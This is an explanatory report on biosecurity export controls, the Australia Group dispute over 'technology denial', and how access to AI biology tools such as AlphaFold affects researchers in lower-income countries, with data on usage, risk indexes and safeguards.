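# AI biology tools, biosecurity controls and access for researchers in developing countries

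## Why do many developing countries call export controls on biology "technology denial"?

Biosecurity controls are rules meant to keep dangerous organisms, and the equipment and knowledge for working with them, away from anyone who might build a weapon. Governments have applied them to physical goods for decades. Some AI developers have recently applied similar rules to software, because a model that predicts or designs proteins and genomes can help a laboratory find a drug and might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. For more than thirty years, since well before these newer rules, many developing countries have accused wealthier ones of "technology denial", which means withholding peaceful technology and giving security as the reason.

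The dispute centers on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. According to Wikipedia's article *Biological Weapons Convention*, 189 states have joined. They promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. Article I of the treaty (*BTWC Text*, 1972) covers agents and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and no part of the treaty lists forbidden germs. A culture of anthrax bacteria is therefore lawful for making vaccines but not weapons, and an outsider may not be able to tell which a building is used for.

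The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) created no inspectorate to check whether parties comply, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to chemical plants. A government that suspects a fellow party can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Parties spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added compliance checks, but the talks ended in 2001 without agreement, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2022). The parties also make decisions by consensus, so a single government can block a decision, and a dispute over one article can hold up work on the others.

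### Articles III and X

Two promises in the Biological Weapons Convention are in tension. Under Article III, each party promises not to transfer the means of biological warfare "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly", and "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" any state to acquire them. Under Article X, the parties promise to facilitate, and have the right to take part in, "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. Its second paragraph says states should carry out the treaty so as to "avoid hampering the economic or technological development" of its parties.

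Suppose a public vaccine maker in a developing country orders a large fermenter, a vessel for growing bacteria under controlled conditions that could also be used to make a weapon. The exporting government has doubts about the buyer and refuses the sale. It can argue that Article III required the refusal, since a party that ships a fermenter to a weapons programme has assisted that programme. The buyer's government can answer that it signed the same treaty, has no such programme, and has been denied something Article X entitles it to. Both governments may be acting in good faith, but without inspectors they have no way to confirm or disprove the suspicion.

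Article X does little to settle such a case because it does not specify how much exchange is "possible", who must pay for it, or who decides whether a purpose is peaceful. In 2012, Zmorzynska and Jeremias still hoped, in *Managing Technology Transfers under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, that parties might find common ground on what obligations under Article X would be feasible.

### The Australia Group and its critics

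In practice the exporting governments decide, and many of them coordinate their decisions through the Australia Group, an informal body with no treaty behind it. The Group began with chemical weapons, after a UN mission found in 1984 that Iraq had used them against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several governments introduced licensing rules for the relevant chemicals, but buyers exploited the differences between countries' rules, so in 1985 Australia brought 15 countries together to make the rules match. The Group extended its work to biology at the start of the 1990s.

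Australia Group members now require export licences for items on five common lists, which cover chemical precursors; chemical plant and equipment; biological equipment and its related technology and software; human and animal pathogens and toxins; and plant pathogens (Brockmann, 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Each government issues or refuses its own licences, but members tell one another in confidence what they have refused. Under a "no undercut" rule, a member consults before approving a sale essentially identical to one that another member has refused, so one refusal can make it harder for a buyer to get the item from other members.

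The Group has 42 member states and the European Union. None of the states is African, and only a handful, including Argentina, Mexico and India, are low- or middle-income by the World Bank's classification. The entry rules help explain this. An applicant must have an effective export control system and the consent of every existing member. It must also make, export or tranship the listed goods, so a country that only buys them does not qualify.

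The most sustained opposition has come from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states formed outside the two Cold War blocs. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*, its members point out that they have already made a legally binding promise not to acquire these weapons. They see no reason why the Australia Group, a self-selected club, should vet them again, and they consider its controls contrary to Article X. States outside the Group also complain that its entry criteria are too strict and that refusing a country membership amounts to accusing it of wanting chemical or biological weapons.

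The obvious weakness in the first of these arguments is that signing the BWC is poor proof of compliance when nobody inspects for it. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries and ran a vast secret weapons programme anyway. But this does not fully justify the suppliers' position, because their own signatures are equally poor proof, yet the Australia Group doubts only those of buyers.

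Iran, China, India and Pakistan were among the states that pressed the complaint hardest. They were not the poorest members of the movement or, in China's case, of its allies. In the late 1990s, US officials reviewing other sources of controlled items found that China, India and Iran could supply listed viruses or bacteria, and that China, India and Pakistan could supply listed equipment. These states had their own biological industries to build, and some had particular reasons to resent supplier clubs. India and Pakistan had both faced sanctions over their nuclear tests. The Australia Group (2026) still singled out three countries, Iran, Russia and North Korea, for suspected weapons activities in the chair's statement after its latest annual meeting. The complaint is made on behalf of developing countries in general, but the states pressing it hardest have been middling powers with their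 own grievances, and their interests may differ from those of a small university laboratory in Malawi.

Governments argued over export controls throughout the failed protocol talks. Most delegations accepted that the controls had some value against proliferation, but non-aligned delegations wanted a committee to oversee cooperation under Article X. Other governments resisted giving such a committee the power to prescribe new measures or judge how well each state was sharing. The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001, and still says in its Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2022 Annual Report* that it did so partly because the text would have "removed effective barriers to proliferation".

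The dispute eased for a while after that. In 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to maintain some form of export controls, and most countries that have since built such systems used some version of the Australia Group's lists. India, a leading critic, joined the Group in 2018, which suggests that part of its objection had been to its exclusion from the suppliers' rule-making. India still does not fully side with the suppliers, though. China brought resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology to the UN General Assembly in 2021, 2022 and 2024, which many governments understood as an attack on all the supplier groups. The Assembly adopted all three. Every Australia Group member voted against or abstained, and India abstained each time.

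Brockmann reads the support for these resolutions as a sign of grievances much wider than biology. Governments' votes were also about unilateral sanctions, particular licences they had failed to get, and the contest between China and the United States. The votes therefore reflect distrust, but they are a poor measure of how much biological technology anyone has lost. That distrust persists inside the BWC too. Transfer controls remained among the most deeply contested subjects at talks in August 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

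### The members' reply, and the numbers

Members of the Australia Group deny that they are withholding anything from honest buyers. Romania's National Agency for Export Controls argued in *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005) that members refuse an export only where they have a well-founded concern that the buyer will divert it to weapons. It said that licensing affects sales to a small number of countries and has a minimal effect on total trade. It also said that licensing helps trade, because a company with a licence need not fear that it is unwittingly supplying a weapons programme. The Australia Group made the same claim in 2026, saying that effective controls provide the confidence that makes trade in sensitive goods possible. Although critics call export controls an obstacle to cooperation, members offer help with drafting export control laws as a form of assistance under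 Article X, and UNOG, the UN's Geneva office, lists the offer in its database of such assistance.

The Group's guidelines, which the Romanian booklet reprints, cite both articles of the treaty. The guidelines are not intended to impede trade or cooperation "that could not contribute to" weapons activities or terrorism. Article X is broader because it protects exchange for peaceful purposes, and a fermenter bought for vaccines could still contribute to a weapon. The exporting government may refuse a licence only if it judges that the goods are meant for weapons or that there is a significant risk of diversion, a narrower test than whether they could contribute to a weapon. But that judgement is "sole and sovereign", so the buyer cannot appeal to anyone else.

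US licensing figures support the claim that outright refusal is rare. In fiscal year 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses these exports, approved 4,428 applications for items on the Australia Group's lists, denied 33, and returned 292 without a decision. It denied about 0.7 percent of these applications, compared with 1.9 percent for all the goods it licenses. Older figures for biological items alone look similar. The bureau's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, counted 509 applications in fiscal 1998 in *Biological Agents and Associated Equipment and Technical Data*, of which it approved 484 and denied two. In fiscal 2001 it received 563, approved 460 and denied one.

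The members give these numbers more weight than they deserve. About a hundred of the 2001 applications were neither approved nor denied, and to a laboratory waiting for a freeze-dryer, an application returned undecided may feel much like a refusal. The 2022 figures combine chemical and biological goods and don't separate buyers by country, so they cannot show whether poorer countries fare worse. They also leave out sales that nobody tried to make. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that approval rates for Chinese companies on a US restricted list look high partly because most firms don't apply when they expect to be denied. Nobody knows how far that holds for African or South Asian universities, but a supplier that finds the paperwork tiresome can decline an order without any licensing office recording it.

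Whether an exporter needs a licence can also depend on the destination. Under US rules in the late 1990s, exporters of listed pathogens needed a licence for every destination except Canada, while exporters of listed equipment needed one only for specified countries. Someone buying a fermenter in one of those countries had to wait for a licensing decision that buyers elsewhere avoided, even if the sale was eventually approved. In 2022, the average wait across all US export licences was 37 days.

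### Biological AI tools and the controls on them

Unlike the physical goods discussed so far, a biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, measured protein structures or whole genomes, to predict, interpret or design biological parts. In a common form of training, a computer hides parts of millions of sequences, has the model predict what is missing, and adjusts the model's internal numbers after each error, so that they come to reflect which sequences evolution has tended to keep. One kind of tool takes a protein's sequence and predicts its three-dimensional shape. Another kind does the reverse, proposing a sequence for a shape the scientist specifies or for a target the protein should stick to. Only this second kind is a biodesign tool. Both kinds produce a string of letters or a set of coordinates, and a person still needs training to interpret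 the output and a laboratory to make anything from it.

Unlike specialised biological AI tools, frontier language models are general. They are the most capable models of their kind, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and they learn mostly from text and computer code and answer in ordinary language. They can explain a laboratory method to a beginner, suggest why an experiment failed, or write the code that runs a biological AI tool. People usually worry that a specialised tool might let an expert make something new, and that a language model might help a less skilled person do what experts already can. Both worries apply when a language model operates the specialised tool for the user.

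With either kind of model, much depends on whether the user receives the model's weights or only hosted access. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who has them can run the model on their own computers, retrain it on local data, remove its safeguards, and keep using it if the developer changes its mind or goes out of business. The developer cannot take the weights back. With hosted access, the model stays on the computers of its developer or a platform, and the user sends requests through a website or programming interface. The host can see the requests, refuse some of them, and close the account.

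Hosted access spares a poorly funded laboratory the cost of powerful processors, which it may be unable to afford, but it requires a reliable internet connection and leaves the laboratory dependent on a distant company's goodwill. Having the model's weights would remove that dependence, but only if the laboratory has the machines to run them.

Four kinds of restriction are under discussion. Access tiers give users different levels of permission, with stricter checks for riskier tools and fuller access. Identity checks, which the industry calls know-your-customer (KYC) checks after the banking practice, establish who a user is, where they work and why they want the product. Withholding means a developer keeps back a model's weights, or leaves out or refuses to publish some of the data behind it. Export controls are laws that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology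 go to certain countries or people.

Only the last of these comes directly from the old dispute. The Australia Group's lists already cover some software, including, by a recent US-proposed addition, programs that operate DNA-synthesis machines, but how licensing law treats a trained AI model is more complicated. The other three are mostly up to companies and research institutes. A private developer that turns away a scientist in Lahore has made no promise under Article X, and it is an open legal question whether a government breaks its own promise by requiring or encouraging such refusals. The distinction may not matter much to the scientist, because someone in a richer country is still deciding whether to trust an application from a poorer one.

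### Intent and effect

The charge of technology denial combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the people who designed a control meant to keep a technology from certain countries. Evidence for this would include whether the rule names countries, what grounds for refusal it allows, and what its drafters said they wanted. The second is that the control hinders researchers in some countries more than researchers elsewhere, whether or not anyone intended it. Testing this would require approval rates and waiting times by country, and some estimate of how many people never applied.

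The intent to deny technology and the effect of denying it can occur separately. A rule that requires the same documents from every applicant names no country and may have no hostile purpose, but it will turn away more people where institutions are small and have no staff to handle the forms. An embargo is meant to deny access, but may have little effect if buyers can go to another seller, as the late-1990s list of alternative suppliers suggests buyers of biological equipment often could. Much of the argument over the Australia Group has overlooked this distinction. Its members answer the charge of technology denial by citing their purposes, while a laboratory that has waited months for a fermenter is complaining about the effect.

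## What has free access to AlphaFold done for researchers in lower-income countries?

AlphaFold is the best-documented case of how scientists in lower-income countries (those that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income) fare without access restrictions. It therefore helps in judging how restrictions affect them. AlphaFold is a family of models from the AI company Google DeepMind that predict the shapes of proteins, and its predictions have been free to anyone with a browser since 2021. If access rules were the main obstacle, scientists in lower-income countries should by now be using AlphaFold about as readily as anyone else.

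### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can now learn the order of the amino acids cheaply by reading it from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment is expensive. For X-ray crystallography, a laboratory has to make the protein in quantity, crystallize it, and work out where the atoms are from how the crystals scatter X-rays. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost of a single structure at around $100,000 or more and the time at months to years. Experimenters have solved about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, while databases now hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences.

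AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough in 2020, needs only a protein's amino acid sequence as input. A program first searches databases for related proteins in other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil their fit unless the other changed too. A neural network trained on experimentally determined structures uses these patterns to predict coordinates for the atoms and a confidence score for each part. In a blind test, its predictions came close to experimental accuracy.

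A parasitologist in Ghana who wants to block an enzyme in the malaria parasite can use AlphaFold's prediction of the enzyme's structure to look for a pocket where a drug might bind, and to decide which compounds are worth buying, before paying for any laboratory work. Experiments are still needed because the prediction can't show that a compound works and is less reliable for flexible stretches of protein.

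### The versions and their terms

Most people who use AlphaFold look up proteins in the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database and never run the model themselves. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) opened the database in 2021 and expanded it a year later to more than 200 million predictions, which anyone can view or download for free.

Scientists have to run the model themselves if their protein is missing from the database, perhaps because it is an engineered variant. The AlphaFold 2 code is open, and its licence allows academic and commercial work, according to *AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3*, a guide by the hosting company centron. Running it locally takes a powerful graphics processor and storage for very large sequence databases. Researchers can avoid both requirements by using ColabFold, a version that runs in a browser on Google's processors, though free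 use is limited.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs, but it comes with more conditions. One way to use it is AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial work that requires a Google account. EMBL-EBI's training page *AlphaFold Server* lists limits of 30 jobs a day and 5,000 tokens per job, where an amino acid counts as one token. The Server accepts only a fixed list of common small molecules, and its terms forbid putting the results into docking or screening programs, which test candidate drugs against a structure. These two restrictions probably matter far more to a laboratory looking for new drugs than the daily quota does.

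The other way is to obtain the model's weights. The code is now open even to companies, but according to the *AlphaFold 3* repository, Google DeepMind grants the weights at its sole discretion and aims to answer requests within two or three business days. Only universities, government bodies and other non-commercial organisations qualify. The request form asks for the applicant's name, country, institutional email address and Google account, and for the institution's country and website. An institution with no website can give another public page that confirms it exists. Each copy of the weights carries an identifier that ties it to the request. The form does not explain whether or how the applicant's country affects the decision.

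Google DeepMind has not presented this as a biosecurity measure, although it looks like an identity check. The company at first offered only the Server, then released the code and weights in November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from a society of American biochemists, pointed out that the company had never explicitly cited biosecurity as its reason for limiting access. The terms forbid commercial use and training a similar model on AlphaFold 3's output. Google DeepMind developed the model with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold, so the restrictions are more likely meant to protect a business than to keep anyone from making a weapon.

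Being refused access to AlphaFold 3 by Google DeepMind is less of a setback for a laboratory because it can use other models instead. Boltz-2, from a group led by MIT researchers, and OpenFold, from a consortium of universities and companies, are open-weight models that do much the same job and allow commercial use. RosettaCommons' *AtomWorks & RosettaFold3 (in Foundry) now open-source on GitHub* (2025) announced another, RosettaFold-3.

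### Who uses it

By November 2025, more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used the AlphaFold database, including over 1 million users in lower-income countries. These figures come from *AlphaFold* (2025), a review of the project's first five years by its leaders, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues. The review does not define a user, so the total may well include students who looked up a single protein.

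A third of the users is a small share for countries with more than four-fifths of the world's population. When Google DeepMind published the figure, these countries included China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh. People in high-income countries were roughly ten times as likely to have used the database. The figure is also weak evidence of use in the poorest countries, because China and India alone could account for most of a million users.

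Comparing countries by population is harsh, though, since most people anywhere have no use for a protein structure. A 2026 preprint on AlphaFold's spread allows a fairer comparison, with scientific output. It uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, to identify about 29,000 life-science publications from 2019 to 2025 that mention AlphaFold or cite any of its four main papers. The publications come from 152 countries and regions. When a paper has authors from several countries, each country is credited with a fraction of it.

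By this count, the United States and China together produced about 44 percent of the AlphaFold literature. All of sub-Saharan Africa produced the equivalent of about 130 papers, compared with Denmark's 324. But African countries publish less biology of every kind, so part of that gap is not specific to AlphaFold. Dividing each country's AlphaFold papers by its other life-science papers removes much of this effect.

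| Country | AlphaFold-related papers | Other life-science papers | AlphaFold papers per 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,857 | 109,068 | 17.0 |
| United States | 7,929 | 586,756 | 13.5 |
| Argentina | 107 | 8,642 | 12.3 |
| Bangladesh | 52 | 6,860 | 7.5 |
| China | 4,430 | 594,931 | 7.4 |
| South Africa | 57 | 9,155 | 6.2 |
| India | 854 | 142,387 | 6.0 |
| Brazil | 221 | 54,193 | 4.1 |
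| Kenya | 3 | 1,891 | 1.8 |
| Indonesia | 38 | 27,307 | 1.4 |
| Nigeria | 14 | 11,702 | 1.2 |

Even after this adjustment, Nigerian life scientists write about AlphaFold at less than a tenth of the American rate. But Argentina's rate is close to that of the United States, and Bangladesh's matches China's, so national income does not fully explain the differences. Some of the remaining difference must reflect what scientists study, since a country whose biologists mostly do field epidemiology has less need for protein structures.

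Lower-income countries produced about a quarter of AlphaFold papers, compared with about 40 percent of other life-science papers, according to the preprint's figures. China and India wrote nearly four-fifths of that quarter. Lower-income countries account for one-third of database users, which is low relative to their population but much closer to their 40 percent share of other life-science papers. Looking up proteins seems to have spread more evenly than publishing research that draws on AlphaFold.

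The counts for the smallest research systems should be read with caution. In these counts, South Sudan has more than three times Kenya's AlphaFold output, and about 9 percent of North Korea's life-science papers are AlphaFold-related. Errors in how OpenAlex assigns authors to countries are a more likely explanation than rapid growth in South Sudan's structural biology research.

The preprint also dates each country's first AlphaFold publication. The median delay was about 21 months longer in low-income countries, the World Bank's poorest group, than in high-income ones, although one figure caption seems to give 21 months as the total delay, not the difference. Part of any such lag reflects how much a country publishes. A country that publishes 40 life-science papers a year will tend to produce its first AlphaFold paper later than one that publishes 80,000, even if its scientists are equally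 interested in using it.

Countries with strong research also dominate the collaborations. The preprint ranks countries by research spending as a share of GDP and by earlier life-science output, which puts China, India, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa in the top group with Germany and Japan. Countries in every group, including the top one, wrote their international AlphaFold papers mainly with partners in the top group. The best-connected countries also took up AlphaFold fastest. This may be because partners abroad pass on skills, but the preprint measures connections using the same AlphaFold papers, so early and heavy users would look well connected in any case.

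### What it changed in research

Scientists who use AlphaFold seem to gain from it, though less than the early excitement suggested. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher, and their structures were less like those already known, but they published only about 2.5 percent more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. The report treats these results as associations, because better-funded or more ambitious scientists may have adopted the tool first.

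Hill and Stein made a cleaner comparison, between proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021 and proteins that did not. AlphaFold added little to what scientists knew about the first group, but it supplied the first structure for most of the second. Basic research on the second group then rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the first. The total number of structures that laboratories solved by experiment barely changed. This fits with the Innovation Growth Lab's finding if the laboratories that took up AlphaFold were already the busy ones. Many of them used its predictions as a starting point for interpreting their own experimental data.

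Hill and Stein found no matching rise in early-stage drug testing against the proteins with newly available structures, although their estimates are noisy and drug companies keep many results private. It is therefore hard, at least for now, to argue that restricting a similar tool would lead to fewer new medicines.

Both studies report averages, and neither was designed to compare rich countries with poor ones. The turn towards neglected proteins is the result most likely to matter in lower-income countries, because well-funded laboratories have studied their diseases and crops less. Hassabis and a co-author gave two examples in Fortune (2026). Scientists at the National University of Malaysia are using AlphaFold to study melioidosis, a bacterial disease deadlier than dengue, and a group at India's Birla Institute of Technology and Science is breeding soybeans that resist charcoal rot. Companies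 choose their best examples to publicise, so these show what is possible but should not be taken as typical.

### Free but hard to use

The AlphaFold database is free, but few papers that use it come from Nigeria or Kenya. In *Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption* (*PLOS Biology*, 2026), Magaña, Gopalasingam and colleagues argue that researchers can have open access to a tool without being able to use it. They draw on published studies and on discussions at a summit of people who teach AlphaFold, many of them from lower-income countries.

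Summit participants named computing as a central obstacle. A few institutions tend to hold the graphics processors and large storage, and researchers elsewhere in the country may have no way to book time on them. Where electricity is unreliable, a power cut can end a job that has been running for hours. Cloud services avoid that risk, but slow connections make them hard to rely on, and researchers have to keep paying for them after the grant has run out.

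Limited computing power is less of a barrier to using the database, which needs almost none from the user's computer, and a lack of skills probably matters more. Magaña and colleagues describe a shortage of trained bioinformaticians and of people to teach them. They also describe workshops that foreign organisations run for a few days and do not repeat. Language difficulties and exercises unrelated to trainees' own research make learning harder.

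The article is a perspective and does not estimate how much each cause contributes. Some of its authors work at Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, which supply AlphaFold, and it suits them to attribute the problems to electricity and training rather than to the supplier's terms. But many of their co-authors work in Uganda, India, Mexico, Tunisia and other lower-income countries, and other scientists report similar problems. Upstream's *Doing science in the age of AI* reports that Bioinformatics Outreach Nigeria surveyed 212 people in its community, of whom half called their work very difficult and another third called it somewhat difficult. The pattern also extends beyond protein research. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), a study of AI use across academic disciplines, singled out sub-Saharan Africa for its low adoption.

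### Training programmes

More than 100 people applied for 20 places at an AlphaFold workshop run by BioStruct-Africa, a non-profit that teaches structural biology, Nji, Cramer and colleagues reported in *Leveraging AlphaFold for innovation and sustainable health research in Africa* (2025). The organisation trained 20 researchers in 2024 and 100 in 2025, and it hopes to train 100 a year for a decade, its co-founder wrote in *AlphaFold can help African researchers to do cutting-edge structural biology* (Nji, 2026). That would give the continent about 1,000 structural biologists if they all stayed, but half of the participants in the 20-place workshop were already taking concrete steps to move to richer countries. They blamed poor laboratories, scarce funding and the lack of practical training at home, which a better AlphaFold licence would not fix.

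To make skills last longer, CABANAnet in Latin America and APBioNet in the Asia–Pacific region organise training around groups of scientists who keep helping one another. Magaña and colleagues report that long mentoring builds expertise, which single workshops rarely do. The AlphaFold summit also taught participants how to train others.

Lack of programming experience was a barrier for a drug discovery programme in Africa. The University of Cape Town's H3D Centre, its associated foundation and Ersilia, a Spanish non-profit that publishes open-source models for infectious disease research, have together trained more than 300 people from 22 African countries. Their models mostly predict whether a small molecule will kill a microbe or harm a patient, which a protein structure alone does not show. *Bridging the AI Divide in Drug Discovery* (Hlozek, Duran-Frigola and colleagues, 2026) reports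 that the organisers first taught with notebooks of ready-made code, but these were still too difficult for laboratory scientists who had never programmed. Ersilia's collection of more than 200 models was free, but people had to type commands to run it, and few kept using it after the course.

The organisers then built a website where a chemist pastes in a list of molecules and gets back a spreadsheet. They report much better engagement, based on satisfaction scores, but do not yet have a count of projects or papers. The models had always been free, but now chemists didn't have to learn to code, and someone else paid for the computers. Places are still scarce, as the in-person workshops could take only 10 to 20 percent of applicants.

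### What a restriction would add

The gap in AlphaFold use between Germany and Nigeria opened without any declared biosecurity control, so a control on a similar tool should not be blamed for the whole of such a gap. The harm a control does is the difference between the research scientists would have done without it and the research they do under it. A restriction does no harm today to a laboratory with no trained user and no dependable electricity, but it could do great harm to the work of one of the hundred people BioStruct-Africa trained in 2025, who have got past the other barriers and would now face a new one.

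Free tools may matter most where researchers can afford nothing else, even if few people use them. A German laboratory that loses a free prediction tool can pay for crystallography or ask a neighbour with the equipment, but a laboratory in Kumasi probably can't do either. Individual cases fit this view. According to Hassabis and colleagues, two Turkish undergraduates, Alper and Taner Karagöl, taught themselves structural biology from online AlphaFold tutorials during the pandemic and have published 15 papers.

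The best statistical support comes from *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025), which tracks 500 leading universities' shares of the papers in 17 top journals. In structural biology, the share held by universities ranked 137th to 500th, the lowest group, rose from just over 24 percent to 30 percent by 2023, while the share held by the highest-ranked universities fell. The paper reports no such shift in fields unrelated to proteins. A later version of its abstract adds that lower-ranked universities came to depend less on top-ranked partners.

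The study doesn't support the same conclusion for Malawi, because a university ranked 400th in the world for biomedicine is wealthy by the standards of most poor countries. Most of the gain in structural biology also came too early for free access to AlphaFold 2 to have caused it. That gain came in the two years after the first AlphaFold won a competition in December 2018, before the database existed and when few considered the model good enough to replace experiments. The later rise in other protein research, from 26 to 30 percent, is more consistent with an effect of free access.

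Argentina and Bangladesh are probably stronger evidence, since scientists there have taken up AlphaFold at rates one would not expect from their countries' incomes. This uptake suggests that free access helps a good deal wherever people have the skills to use it. If so, the two readings are compatible. Removing a free tool would leave most of the existing inequality unchanged but seriously harm a small number of people.

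That damage would also be easy to miss. Kenya produced the equivalent of about three AlphaFold papers in seven years. If a new application form had deterred every scientist behind them, worldwide usage would hardly have changed, and a developer tracking only the total could have concluded in good faith that the form did no harm.

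## Which biological AI tools raise misuse concerns, and what do developers withhold?

Biosecurity specialists don't worry about most biological AI tools. A model that predicts whether a drug will dissolve, or that sorts tissue samples by type, would help an attacker very little. How much a restriction hinders researchers in Kenya or Bangladesh therefore depends on which tools and data it covers. So far, developers have withheld a small and rather uneven selection.

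### What makes a tool worrying

The main fear is a pandemic, because a virus that passes between people can harm populations everywhere, while a toxin harms only the people it reaches. Specialists therefore pay most attention to tools that might help someone make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, or evade immunity and medicines.

The tools can be sorted by function. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers, concentrates on tools that help design or optimise biological parts or plan experiments. It gives less attention to tools that classify, interpret or check quality. But a tool that only makes predictions can also cause concern if it predicts how a mutation would change a dangerous virus. A vaccine maker needs the same prediction to decide which variant next year's vaccine should cover, and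 the software cannot distinguish that user from someone who intends harm.

An AI tool that can design proteins or genomes may still be a long way from producing a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) distinguishes several achievements: predicting a protein's shape, improving an existing protein, designing a new one, writing a whole genome, getting a living organism from that genome, and getting one with harmful traits. Success at one stage doesn't imply success at the next. Researchers have used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of these genomes worked in the laboratory. But according to the same review, as of September 2026 nobody had published a case of designing a new human pathogen with AI and confirming by experiment that it worked.

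A tool's risk can also change even if nobody alters the tool. Specialised models used to require programming skill, but language models can now run many of them from plain instructions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that researchers have hardly studied how much this adds to the danger, or whether it helps novices more than experts. Security specialists worry about the same convenience that helped African chemists use Ersilia's free models.

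### The Global Risk Index

The most systematic attempt to rank the tools is the Global Risk Index, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research organisation RAND Europe published in September 2025. The team divided the field into eight categories, ranging from protein engineering and vaccine design to predicting pathogens' properties and automating experiments. They found more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries (1,107 according to Chan and colleagues, and 1,131 according to the slides of Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*). They then chose 57 state-of-the-art tools and scored each on what it could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available it was.

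The combined score put each of the 57 tools in one of three bands. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools (23 percent) as red, meaning high concern, and 15 (26 percent) as amber, meaning that someone should look at them case by case. The remaining 51 percent needed no immediate action. Some of the red tools can help predict mutations that might let a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

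Bengio and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools in the top band (61.5 percent) were fully open source. Governments cannot recall software that anyone may already have copied, so a new access rule could cover only the successors of those eight tools.

The index counted availability towards each tool's score, so of two equally capable tools, the open one was more likely to land in the red band. The 61.5 percent figure therefore does not quite prove that developers are careless with their most dangerous work. Chan and colleagues also report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, and that 82.5 percent of the 57 tools had at least one open component. Developers seem to have published worrying and harmless tools in much the same way, probably because academic biologists publish by habit.

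The 23 percent covers only the 57 tools the team picked for being at the frontier, so it does not describe biological AI in general. The 13 tools are little more than 1 percent of everything the team found, although the other thousand or so did not get the same scrutiny.

Outsiders cannot check these judgements. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a hackathon paper by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), points out that the index does not name the tools it scored. RAND is building a successor that will offer summaries to the public and detailed assessments only to trusted government audiences. The secrecy is understandable, since naming the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them. But a health ministry without access to the detailed assessments might face restrictions on a tool without seeing why it was considered dangerous.

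### How few tools have safeguards

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that found only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which probably describes the same survey, adds that the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tend to have more safeguards.

Epoch AI, a research group, has since extended its count to 1,196 models released from about September 2024 onwards. In its *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 3.2 percent of models had a documented safeguard, and more than half of those were frontier language models. Among models other than frontier language models, the share was 1.4 percent, or about 17 models. These low figures are less alarming than they seem, because they include models that need no safeguards. But Epoch AI did not test the safeguards it counted, so some may not work.

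In the same database, only 3.8 percent of the models were available solely through a programming interface, so developers rarely insist on hosted access. But only 23 percent came with open weights, while 58 percent came with the code for running the model. A laboratory that gets the code without the weights has to train the model itself, which a poor laboratory may be unable to do. Most of those developers were university groups with no declared security purpose, so ordinary academic practice may well keep more models from poor laboratories than biosecurity concerns do.

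### Where AlphaFold falls

Because the index is anonymous, the public cannot know how AlphaFold scored or whether it was among the 57. Judging by the index's criteria, AlphaFold 2 is probably not in the red band. It is mature and free, which would raise its score, but it predicts a protein's shape and doesn't indicate how to make a pathogen worse. That places it at the first of the stages that Chan and colleagues describe. It has some relevance to the later stages, since protein designers use structure predictors to check their designs, and Epoch AI counted seven newer models that developers had adapted from AlphaFold 2.

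Before releasing AlphaFold, Google DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in biology, security, ethics and safety, according to Hassabis's *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe* (2022). Hassabis did not report what the experts concluded. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024), Google DeepMind concluded that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release and did not materially raise the risk compared with other leading, readily available structure predictors.

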